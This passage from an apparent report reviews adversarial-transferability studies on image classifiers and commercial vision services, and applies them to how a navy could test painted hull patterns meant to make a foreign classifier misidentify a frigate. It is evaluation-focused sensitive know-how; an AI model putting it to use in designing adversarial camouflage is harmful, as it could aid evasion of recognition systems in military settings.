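On average, the result lies between the two predictions, but neither rule works for individual networks. The chevrons had less effect on IResNet-18 than either rule predicts, and more on FaceNet. The multiplied predictions are very uncertain because they depend on the small effect of 0.06 on TransFace, and the two conditions differed in much more than the paint. Still, the other three results were not enough to predict the effect on real faces for these networks.

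Factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Mao and colleagues checked for interactions between the ways they had trained their source models. In object recognition, including these interactions raised the share of variation the analysis explained only from 89.9% to 90.2%, so the effects were nearly additive. The study did not test wear. Its findings come mainly from ResNets, and Mao and colleagues state that they extend to other source architectures only if the effect of architecture is also additive.

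### What carries over from faint perturbations

Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, and Li and colleagues did the same with ten networks. Every error can then be attributed to the attack, and a navy could use the same method. But this selection also excludes difficult photographs, such as distant or hazy ones, where a weak pattern might be enough to cause an error. The navy should report results for those as well, along with the classifier's accuracy on them without the pattern.

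Both benchmarks also train all their source and target models on the same data, ImageNet, which makes them grey-box tests in the terms used here. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude transfer between data sets from their 2022 study. The results are therefore of little help with the question about the narrow-data and broad-data frigate classifiers.

The commercial services are closer to a foreign navy's classifier, because Mao and colleagues knew neither the services' architecture nor their training data. Averaged over all the ResNet attacks, the error rate ranged from 6% on Aliyun to 23% on Google. These rates include errors the services would have made without an attack.

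The services in this study return several labels at once, and a correct answer for a baseball might be "sports". Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each object and set a confidence threshold for each service, using unaltered photographs. If a navy's classifier returns "vessel", "grey ship" and "frigate" together, the navy should likewise decide which answers count as recognition before it tests the painted ship.

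The rankings of attack methods are less likely to carry over to painted hulls. In object recognition, the single-step fast gradient sign method produced an error rate on the services 7 points higher than projected gradient descent did. A bold painted design has to change much more than a faint perturbation, so one small step is unlikely to produce a good design. The benchmarks' tests of visibility also do not apply to a painted hull, and Zhao and colleagues excluded conspicuous designs from their 2022 study.

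There is still no common standard, even for faint perturbations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and concluded that the lack of agreed criteria may have biased how existing methods were assessed. They propose a benchmark for image classifiers, as Li and colleagues did three years earlier.
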